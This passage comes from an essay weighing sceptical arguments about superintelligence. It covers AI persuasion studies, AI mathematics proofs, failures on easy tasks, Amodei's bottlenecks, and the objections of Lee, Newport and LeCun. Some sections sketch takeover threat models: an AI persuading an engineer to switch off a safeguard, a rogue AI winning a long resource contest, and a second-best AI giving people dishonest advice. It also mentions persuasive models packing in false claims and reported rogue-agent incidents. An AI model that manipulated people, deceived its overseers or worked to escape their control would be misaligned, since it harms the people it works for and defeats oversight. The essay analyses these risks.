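| Lin and colleagues | About 2,300 in their American study | Earlier measurements of campaign advertisements | About 4 points towards Kamala Harris among likely Trump voters, roughly four times the effect of an advertisement |

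Only the first two had human persuaders in the same experiment, and none of those persuaders was a professional. The prediction was about trained humans, so a fair test would need experienced salespeople, negotiators or fraudsters, who may still be much more persuasive than a model that beats members of an online panel.

Of the four, only the quiz experiment tested whether AI could get people to act against their own interest. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, so being talked into a wrong one cost them money. They followed misleading advice 46 per cent of the time when it came from the AI and 35 per cent when it came from a person. For correct advice, the figures were 89 and 85 per cent. The AI's lead was therefore larger when its advice was harmful, the opposite of what the prediction would suggest.

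This is still a weak test. The stakes were small, and the quiz takers who lost money thought they were choosing the right answer. Victims of investment fraud make the same kind of mistake, so the result is some evidence about deception. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade an engineer to switch off a safeguard the engineer knows is important, the kind of case that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control.

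Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much more persuasive models could become. Additional training for persuasiveness made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Gains that large from simple changes suggest that earlier models were much less persuasive than they could have been. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, and more of these claims were false. However, participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to keep reading. Outside an experiment, most people can stop reading before an argument persuades them.

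AI has therefore already surpassed ordinary persuaders in short written conversations. Whether it can beat the best human persuaders when someone has a lot to lose remains open, because these experiments didn't test it.

### Mathematics

In mathematics AI has clearly gone beyond earlier human work. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when someone places n points on a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found that rescaling the grid does better, with at least

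n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs for some positive constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that the exponent must always approach 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. There are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Mathematicians had had 80 years to find such an arrangement, and many of them had believed that none existed.

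The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how hard it is for computers to solve certain problems even approximately. It involves a network of points, each of which must be given one of k colours. Each link between two points has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, finding a solution is easy, because choosing one point's colour fixes its neighbours' colours, and so on through the network. Khot conjectured that when a few rules must fail and k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell networks where nearly all the rules can be satisfied from networks where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

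Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had completed a proof of a weaker version by 2018, in which only half the rules can be satisfied in the good case. OpenAI released an AI proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026. The result settles how well fast algorithms can do on many practical problems, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Two standard examples give a sense of the advance:

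| Problem | Best fast algorithm | Best result that earlier human proofs left possible | Best result possible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide | 87.8% of the maximum | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| Choose the fewest points that touch every link | Twice the minimum | 1.41 times the minimum | Twice the minimum |

In both cases, the gap between what algorithms achieve and what anyone had proved impossible has closed. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This means the AI did more than search faster through methods people already had.

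The most recent result disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was one of the main open problems in topology. Two shapes match continuously if someone could stretch one into the other without tearing it, and smoothly if they could also do so without creating corners or creases. In 1956 John Milnor discovered "exotic" spheres in seven dimensions, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The conjecture says that none exist in four dimensions, but six papers dated 4 December 2026 construct some. An internal OpenAI model found them, according to GeekRadar's report that month, and the main result has a proof in Lean.

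Some AI results exceed human work by a smaller margin. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician announced in November extends to a more general form of the hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger reports that someone announced a proof of the general form made without AI on the same day, so people may have been about to settle that problem anyway.

Famous successes also don't show how often AI fails. First Proof, a project by mathematicians, tests AI systems on ten research problems that people have solved but whose solutions are unpublished. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven right in June. Mathematicians had solved all ten, but each contributed a problem from their own field, and few could have solved six across so many fields. The models tested in June are also older than the systems that produced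 the autumn's results.

The claim that AI cannot be much more capable than humans fails for finding proofs. AI settled questions that the best mathematicians had not, even though they had decades, computers and each other's help. Defending the claim by saying that they would have succeeded eventually leaves it with no observable consequences, because the same could be said of nearly any superhuman achievement. The results are stronger evidence against Chollet's suggestion that smart people with tools are close to the optimum than against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for some tasks on which AI far surpasses people.

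### Tasks that people find easy

The same generation of AI still makes mistakes that hardly any adult would. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by a team at Google, has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer a question correctly on every try, including slightly different versions of it, the average fell to 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text.

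The Google team argues that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on AI. But the team's test, like Chollet's ARC puzzles, is easy for people, so it can't show how far AI could surpass them.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that a person who can solve hard problems in a subject can nearly always solve the easy ones, while AI models may solve a hard problem and fail at a similar but simple one. One of her examples is a word problem that asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. In a study by Apple researchers, irrelevant details like this made every model tested do substantially worse.

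Mitchell gives several reasons to distrust high scores. A model may have seen the test questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model may also be right for the wrong reason, as when one network learned to recognise skin cancer partly from the rulers that doctors often place next to suspicious lesions in photographs. And exams for people are designed on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet.

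These are good objections to the claim that AI has reached human level because it passed an exam, but they apply much less to the results above. No model could have memorised a proof that nobody had written, or the outcome of an election that hadn't happened. The kiwi study also tested models that came out well before those that now get nearly everything right on the Google test. Mitchell's strongest point is about jobs. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and a decade later there was a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. That is a reason to expect AI to affect employment more slowly, but Mitchell nowhere argues that AI can't become much more capable than people.

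### Whether AI only wins where answers can be checked

Some sceptics accept that AI has passed people in chess, programming and mathematics, but think this happens only where a computer can check the answer. There is good reason to expect this pattern, because developers can then have a model attempt millions of problems, score each attempt automatically and reinforce whatever worked. They can't do this when the only way to judge an answer is to ask an expert or wait ten years for the outcome.

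The clearest evidence for the sceptics comes from a test of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. *TASTE* estimated that a human expert would agree 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. AI's judgement of research proposals therefore doesn't seem to have improved along with its mathematics.

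Persuasion is a partial counterexample, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet outdid paid human persuaders even though a computer can't check whether an argument convinces people. An automatic score isn't always enough for AI to win, either. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, the models could measure exactly how well each of their training methods worked, but they still fell far short of the human method. Mathematics also depends less on automatic checking than the sceptics' account implies. People did the checking for the unit distance problem, and although Lean can confirm that a finished proof is correct, it can't show which construction to try, which was the hard part of the Unique Games Conjecture.

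Quick and reliable feedback helps AI a great deal, and AI's clearest victories are on tasks that provide it, though the pattern has exceptions. Even if it had none, it would support a version of the no-method claim, that developers don't yet know how to train AI well on tasks without such feedback. It would not show that AI can't go far beyond the human level on those tasks. People also learn research judgement from slow and unreliable feedback, over a few decades and a few dozen projects, which gives little reason to think their judgement is the best possible.

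## Maciej Cegłowski and Timothy B. Lee: more intelligence brings little more power

People who make the low-returns claim can accept that machines will think far better than humans, but they doubt that this will let machines achieve much more. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued for this claim in 2016 with jokes about cats. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a more careful case after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

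### Clever people and stubborn animals

Cegłowski gave his talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", at a web conference in Zagreb. The text version, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), begins with the premises he thinks Bostrom's argument needs. One is that no physical law "puts a cap on intelligence at the level of human beings". He compares this to speed: someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out.

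Cegłowski also doubts that greater intelligence would let an AI get its way. In his best-known example, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his whole career studying cats and still be unable to talk an unwilling one into going in. Cegłowski thinks a new AI would be in a similar position, because it would have no body and would have to rely on talking. Einstein could have tried to force a cat into the carrier, but his intelligence would hardly have helped him do it. Groups of people can also fail to control less intelligent animals. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks set out to kill the emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and outlasted them.

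The cat is a poor stand-in for people because it doesn't understand speech, while an AI shares a language with the people it talks to. And owners much less clever than Hawking get cats into carriers every day, often by putting food inside. A less intelligent animal can win one encounter while people still decide where its species lives. The emus won that campaign, but settlers had wiped out the emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island a century earlier.

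Cegłowski's better example is Intel's chip designers. He says that if they were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip, because their skill depends on a civilisation's tools and suppliers. This is close to Chollet's argument that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. The example is a good reason to doubt that a mind could achieve much without resources. But an AI would start out in an economy that already makes chips, and could order parts and hire people.

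He comes closest to the ceiling claim when he speculates that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter being might be crippled by despair. He says only that this could be true for all anyone knows. Much of the rest of the talk is about motives and culture. He says the smartest person he ever met spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*, and he calls belief in superintelligence a form of religion. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) featured this part of the talk ten years later. These arguments may explain why some people find the idea of superintelligence attractive, but they have no bearing on how capable a machine could be.

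### Lee on systems too complex to predict

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee divides the argument for doom into three steps: people will build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. He broadly accepts the first step and thinks people who dismiss superintelligence as too distant are complacent. He also agrees that developers can't reliably give AI the goals they want, but he rejects the claim that superhuman AI will gain great power over the physical world.

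Lee's main argument uses Yudkowsky and Soares's own point against them. In their book, they say that engineers grow AI models rather than craft them, so nobody can predict in detail what will come out. They compare this with evolution, saying that nobody, however clever, could have foreseen the peacock's tail. But they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Lee replies that living things are also grown, and that some systems are so complex that nobody will ever fully understand or control them. He expects this to be true of wars, elections and cultural change too. Past a certain point, he argues, even the cleverest mind has to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

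This is a strong objection to the one-week guess but a weaker argument for a general limit, because a designer needn't predict everything about a system to make something useful with it. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what DNA was. A superintelligence that needed ten rounds of experiments to make a new organism would not be all-powerful, but it would be far ahead of a laboratory that needed a hundred.

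Lee also thinks chess is a misleading model of conflict. Both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept the political power. But the scientists weren't trying to take it, so the example is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had.

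In 2026 Lee wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who don't. *The Three AI Pills* quotes the remark and relays a possible reply, that as intelligence becomes cheaper, AI can run many more experiments at once, even if each takes as long as before. Mowshowitz doubts Lee would accept this. Lee's position is that more intelligence brings little more power. His essay puts no ceiling on intelligence. He expects the first superhuman AI to be slightly smarter than the smartest people, but doesn't suggest that progress would end there.

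### When extra intelligence stops mattering

The reader who compared intelligence to roundness said the argument doesn't assume that intelligence has a cap or that people are near the top. This makes it the strongest form of the low-returns claim, because evidence that machines keep getting smarter doesn't count against it.

A wheel shows how the analogy works. Suppose an engineer makes a wheel as a regular polygon with n sides, whose corners are R from the axle. As it rolls, the axle rises and falls by

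R · (1 − cos(π/n))

For a wheel with R = 30 centimetres, this gives:

| Sides | Height of each bump |
|---|---|
| 8 | 23 mm |
| 20 | 3.7 mm |
| 100 | 0.15 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 mm |

The engineer can always make the wheel rounder by adding sides. Going from 8 sides to 100 turns a useless wheel into a good one, but going from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference a passenger could feel.

The analogy is a reason to expect little from superintelligence only if people are already near the 100-sided wheel. The reader admitted having no idea whether it was right, or what evidence would support it. The value of extra roundness also depends on the job. It doesn't help a cart, but in 2004 NASA launched a satellite containing quartz balls within about 40 atoms' thickness of perfect spheres. Physicists needed balls that round to measure how the Earth's rotation drags space and time around with it. Intelligence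 has many more uses than roundness, including some that nobody has thought of, so its value could level off for one job and rise steeply for another.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give the low-returns claim an economic mechanism. They divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I. A school, for example, needs classrooms and teachers as well as good teaching materials, and better materials can only do so much without the rest. A simple version of their model, with equal weights, gives output as

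Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one part can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, so each needs the other. When it is positive, they are substitutes. With P fixed at 1, the results for ρ = −1 and ρ = 0.5 are:

| Intelligence | Output if the two are complements | Output if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
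| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

In the complements column, output stays below 2 no matter how much intelligence increases. Kording and Marinescu use complements as their baseline, borrowing an estimate of how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines. They also cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that each contribution to science takes more and more researchers. Computing became dramatically cheaper but added only moderately to economic growth, and language models had raised productivity only slightly by the time Kording and Marinescu wrote.

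In this model, output has a limit but intelligence grows without end. The limit also stays fixed only while the physical part, P, stays the same. If better robots and factory designs doubled P, the limit would double too. The evidence on IQ and research concerns people, who differ from one another far less than a superintelligence would differ from any of them. The evidence on computers and language models is more relevant, but those machines still relied on people for most intellectual work. Kording and Marinescu treat the dispute as being about a number that economists can try to measure, but their model doesn't settle what that number will be once machines do most of the thinking.

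### How far ahead anyone can predict

Some tasks have a limit that no intelligence could remove. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for such limits in chaos theory. They point out that AI can have little room to outperform people either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

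Predicting a chaotic system far ahead is hard in this way, because small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and it grows at a rate λ, the error after a time t is e₀ · e^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/e₀)

The initial error is inside a logarithm, so each tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time to the prediction. In the earlier weather example, where errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about 20 days. The gain may be even smaller for the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

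Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case. Each time the ball hits one of the round discs on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disc, and nobody can say which way the ball will go next. Taking an atom as a ten-millionth of a millimetre, the same growth rate gives these horizons:

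| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces anyone can predict |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| The size of an atom | 12 |

More intelligence would help little in predicting the ball's path, as arithmetic shows. A superintelligence that measured the ball a million times more precisely than a person, to within the width of an atom instead of 0.1 mm, could predict fewer than nine more bounces. Quantum uncertainty would keep it from predicting much further.

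Heninger and Johnson say that machines could still do far better than people on undoubtedly many tasks, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that scientists have missed. They also suggest that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. But fraudsters and advertisers manipulate people without predicting exactly what they will do, and the AI models in the persuasion experiments didn't need exact predictions either.

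### Steering without predicting

Prediction is only part of skill. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that Heninger had analysed a table with no player and then drawn a conclusion about how well anyone could play. Good players keep the ball where they can control it and react to its movement, rather than trying to foresee twelve bounces.

Someone who can intervene often enough doesn't need a long horizon. If a controller measures a system with an error ε and corrects its course every τ seconds, the error just before each correction is only

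ε · e^(λτ)

If a machine could measure the pinball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce, the error would never exceed about 0.5 mm. Without correction, the error would be much larger than the table after 12 bounces. Engineers control fusion plasmas in a similar way. Nobody can predict the detailed motion of a turbulent plasma far ahead, but a reactor's control system keeps the plasma away from the walls by measuring its position and shape and adjusting the magnets thousands of times a second.

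So chaos makes foresight less useful and quick reactions more useful. Machines have a larger lead over people in reaction speed than in almost anything else. One LessWrong reader called chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push in the right place can have a large effect later.

Steering a chaotic system also has limits. Another reader pointed out that a controller that loses contact with such a system soon loses control of it. Other people may also be steering it, and if they react quickly they can counteract the first controller. These limits apply more to Lee's examples than to a plasma, because an army resists being steered and nobody can adjust every voter's opinion thousands of times a second. A superintelligence might therefore be far better than people at running a reactor but only somewhat better at winning an election.

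### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier laboratory Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of these bottlenecks in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI". He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

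Economists speak of the marginal return to labour or capital, meaning how much one more unit adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes to ask the same about intelligence, and lists five factors that could hold it back:

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, so experiments take time |
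| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Dario Amodei rejects two extreme views: that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and that it would add very little. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised the second as a concern, though he doesn't think they fully hold it. In biology, he expects AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what people would have achieved in 50 to 100.

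His reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that these seem to depend on talent, because the same people often make several. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. More or better minds might have noticed sooner. This is reasonable evidence that returns to intelligence are still high in biology, although he acknowledges that the tenfold speed-up is a guess.

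AI can speed up research greatly and still be limited by how long experiments take. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with six months of thinking and then six months of experiments, so it takes ten years. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes five years. If AI also chooses experiments so well that four rounds are enough, it takes two. More intelligence can't bring it below six months unless someone invents a faster experiment. But thousands of such projects can run at the same time. This is why Amodei is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten.

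Amodei also expects the bottlenecks to ease, since AI could help build a bigger particle accelerator or develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader of the essay thinks he still overstates the bottlenecks, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around them.

Amodei writes in a footnote that "AI will continue to get smarter quickly", but that other factors will eventually limit what it can do. He therefore accepts diminishing returns to intelligence without claiming that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. His version of the low-returns claim is also mild. Williams gives a century of technological progress in a decade as an example of the radical change that believers in superintelligence expect, and Amodei's forecast for biology is about as large. Amodei wrote in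 *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

### Particular feats and competition

The low-returns argument is strongest against predictions of particular feats. There are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence, however clever, will forecast the weather a year ahead or cure ageing within a week of its creation. But each feat needs its own argument, because the limit on weather forecasts follows from the mathematics of chaos, while the limit on medical research depends on how fast experiments could become.

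Much less follows from the argument about who would win if machines and people wanted different things. A competitor only has to do better than its rivals, not come close to the physical limit. Mowshowitz compares this to James Bond, who may not have an impossible gadget but certainly has a gun, which is enough. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's work, says the outcome depends on how close people are to the limit on the skills that matter. If people are close on many of them, perhaps with the help of narrow AI, they may not be at much of a disadvantage.

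Even a small advantage can decide a long contest. Suppose a machine starts with 10 units of resources and people have 1,270. They compete for one unit at a time until one side has everything, and the machine wins each round with probability p. Its chance of winning the whole contest is almost exactly

1 − ((1 − p)/p)^10

If p is 0.55, the machine's chance of winning is 87 per cent, even though it began with less than 1 per cent of the resources. Lee's point about unequal resources therefore doesn't settle the matter. But if people can make the machine risk everything it has in each round, it needs seven wins in a row, and its chance falls to 0.55⁷, or about 1.5 per cent. People are in this position if they notice a rogue AI early and can shut it down.

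Lee also argues that someone who would lose to a chess program can run a copy of the program, play its moves and win about half the time. He expects rival laboratories to match the first superhuman AI within a few months, so the best AI would be competing against people advised by the second-best. By the same formula, if that advice reduced p from 0.55 to 0.51, the machine's chance in the first contest would fall from 87 to 33 per cent. This only works if the second-best AI gives honest advice. Lee thinks people will be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals, but he also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can reliably choose a model's goals. If he is right about that, people can't be sure that the AI advising them is trying to help them.

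## Cal Newport, Yann LeCun and others: the machines cannot be built, or not by known methods

Lee accepts that people will probably build superhuman AI and questions only how much power it would gain. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks anyone who makes predictions about such a machine should first explain how to build it. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks most developers are building the wrong kind of system. A few academics go much further and argue that no computer will ever match the human mind.

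### Newport and the cloned dinosaur

In September 2026 several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied the next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. He wrote that nobody has any idea how to create such machines, that "we don't even know if they're possible", and that if they are, many key innovations are still needed. He thinks making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

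The first and last of these statements are about methods, and the second leaves open what is possible. Someone who discusses how many innovations superintelligence still needs is presumably not sure that it is impossible, although the title sounds like a denial.

In an earlier essay, Newport imagined a scientist giving an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would interrupt to ask how anyone was going to bring dinosaurs back. Newport thinks people who warn about superintelligence skip the same question. His comparison is a good argument for doubting that anyone knows how to build superintelligence, but a poor one for doubting that it can be built, because *Tyrannosaurus* once existed. Biologists can also name the obstacle to cloning one, which is that DNA decays. The oldest DNA anyone has read is about two million years old, and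 the last *Tyrannosaurus* died 66 million years ago. Newport doesn't name a comparable obstacle to superintelligence.

One reader of that essay, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models, asked him to say outright whether he thought superintelligence was impossible, like time travel. The reader argued that brains work by algorithms nobody has discovered yet, and that these could be run on chips fast enough and at a large enough scale to amount to superintelligence. Another reader answered that a thing can be physically possible and still be too hard to build, and gave the example of mind-reading, which should be possible because thoughts are physical, but which nobody seems close to achieving. This reply is fair, but it defends only the claim that nobody has a method for building superintelligence.

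The safety researcher had also met many people who have only recently heard of AI and don't know that there are kinds other than language models. When they hear that language models can't become superintelligent, they conclude that no AI can. Newport doesn't make this mistake, and stresses that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that play games, study proteins and drive cars, have little to do with language models.

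### LeCun's objections to language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. Fortune (2026) reports that he became unpopular there for saying that language models would not lead to human-level AI, let alone the superintelligence that Mark Zuckerberg wanted. In November 2025 he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has $1.03 billion to pursue a different approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun and the companies that make language models therefore have opposing financial interests in whether those models succeed.

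LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss three limitations of language models. The first is that their method of learning doesn't transfer well from text to the physical world. A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which is practical because there are only about 100,000 of them. But even a tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, where each pixel can have one of 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No model can give a probability to each version, and most details of the next moment in a video are unpredictable anyway.

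The second limitation is in planning. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. The system can then compare sequences of actions before choosing one. A pure language model produces one word after another without any such search. Some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, but LeCun considers this a very primitive kind of search.

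The third is that developers can't train a model for every question. They can pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but unusual ones always remain, and a model that seemed brilliant can give a foolish answer to one of them.

LeCun has also argued in talks since 2023 that errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n words stays correct is

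(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. But the formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that notices a wrong step and goes back can stay accurate for much longer. The long proofs that AI produced in 2026 would have been practically impossible if errors accumulated as the formula assumes.

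LeCun could reply that the systems behind those proofs were not pure language models, as he already says of systems that generate many answers and choose among them. But then his objections to pure language models don't show what developers can achieve by adding search, checking and memory to them. His third objection has held up better, because even the best models still make mistakes on some questions that people find easy, as the Google test showed.

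### A different way to learn

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which ignores details that it can't predict. He compares it with the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity without tracking a single molecule. In a JEPA, one network, the encoder E, turns each observation into a short summary. Another, the predictor P, forecasts the next summary. If x is the present observation, a is an action and y is the observation that follows, training tries to minimise

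‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can make every prediction perfect by giving every observation the same summary, but the predictions are then useless. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is one of the main difficulties of the method.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a recent JEPA for controlling robots. It requires the summaries to spread out evenly in every direction, so they can't all be the same. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on tasks with many steps. It also planned 32 times faster, but in tests of learning by imitation it was only competitive with established methods. LeCun's approach is improving quickly, but it still fails more than half of the long tasks, and robot control is a long way from human-level AI.

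### LeCun's expectations for the future

LeCun told Manyika, a senior executive at Google, that he has no doubt that "machines will be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science". He expects scientists to remain in charge of AI systems that may be better than they are at solving problems, and remarks that it is great to work with people smarter than oneself. When Manyika asked whether the human in charge would limit what such systems could discover, LeCun said no.

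He does say that a completely general intelligence is impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. But he uses this to argue that human intelligence is specialised too. If people had general intelligence, he says, a $30 gadget wouldn't beat them at chess. This is a reason to think people are far from the limit on many tasks.

LeCun is much more cautious about timing. Asked at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*). The trade publication Capacity quotes him as saying that AI researchers have long been too optimistic about when machines will become more intelligent than people. In April he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that human-like intelligence will require a new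 approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

His most recent statements are similar. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports his view that AI will improve gradually in many areas, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and take control. This is a version of the no-explosion claim. In an interview that month, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed them on badly designed test environments. This is a view about safety and doesn't imply a limit on AI's capabilities.

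In November, after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Success in mathematics alone is not superintelligence, so he has a point. But other AI systems already drive cars through busy cities, so his example shows only that no single system yet does everything.

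### Marcus, Jordan and Kaplan

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it typically answered 1110. A person who had seen the same examples would probably have guessed that the rule was to copy every digit. Marcus concluded that such networks learn patterns in their training examples but can't reliably apply an abstract rule to new cases.

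A network with a different design could avoid this failure. If it processed every digit with the same connections, it would learn from the other positions how to copy a 1, and could then copy one at the end. Marcus himself recommends a design that combines neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. He regards human-level AI as possible but doubts that language models alone will get there, so his objection is to the current method.

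Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, seems more dismissive. But when an interviewer suggested that he found the concept of superintelligence absurd, Jordan replied, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term" (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He objects to a route to superintelligence that he attributes to Hinton, in which engineers reproduce the brain in silicon, make many copies and combine what the copies learn. He says none of these steps is credible. But engineers already copy neural networks and pool what the copies learn, so the doubtful step is reproducing the brain. Even if Jordan is right about that step, people may find another way to build superintelligence.

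Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, now teaches at Stanford. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that intelligence, like beauty, can't be measured objectively, and calls comparing machines with people "a fool's errand". But he makes such comparisons himself when he writes that self-driving vehicles could reduce the toll of road accidents by 80 to 90 per cent, and that AI can search for security flaws at superhuman speed.

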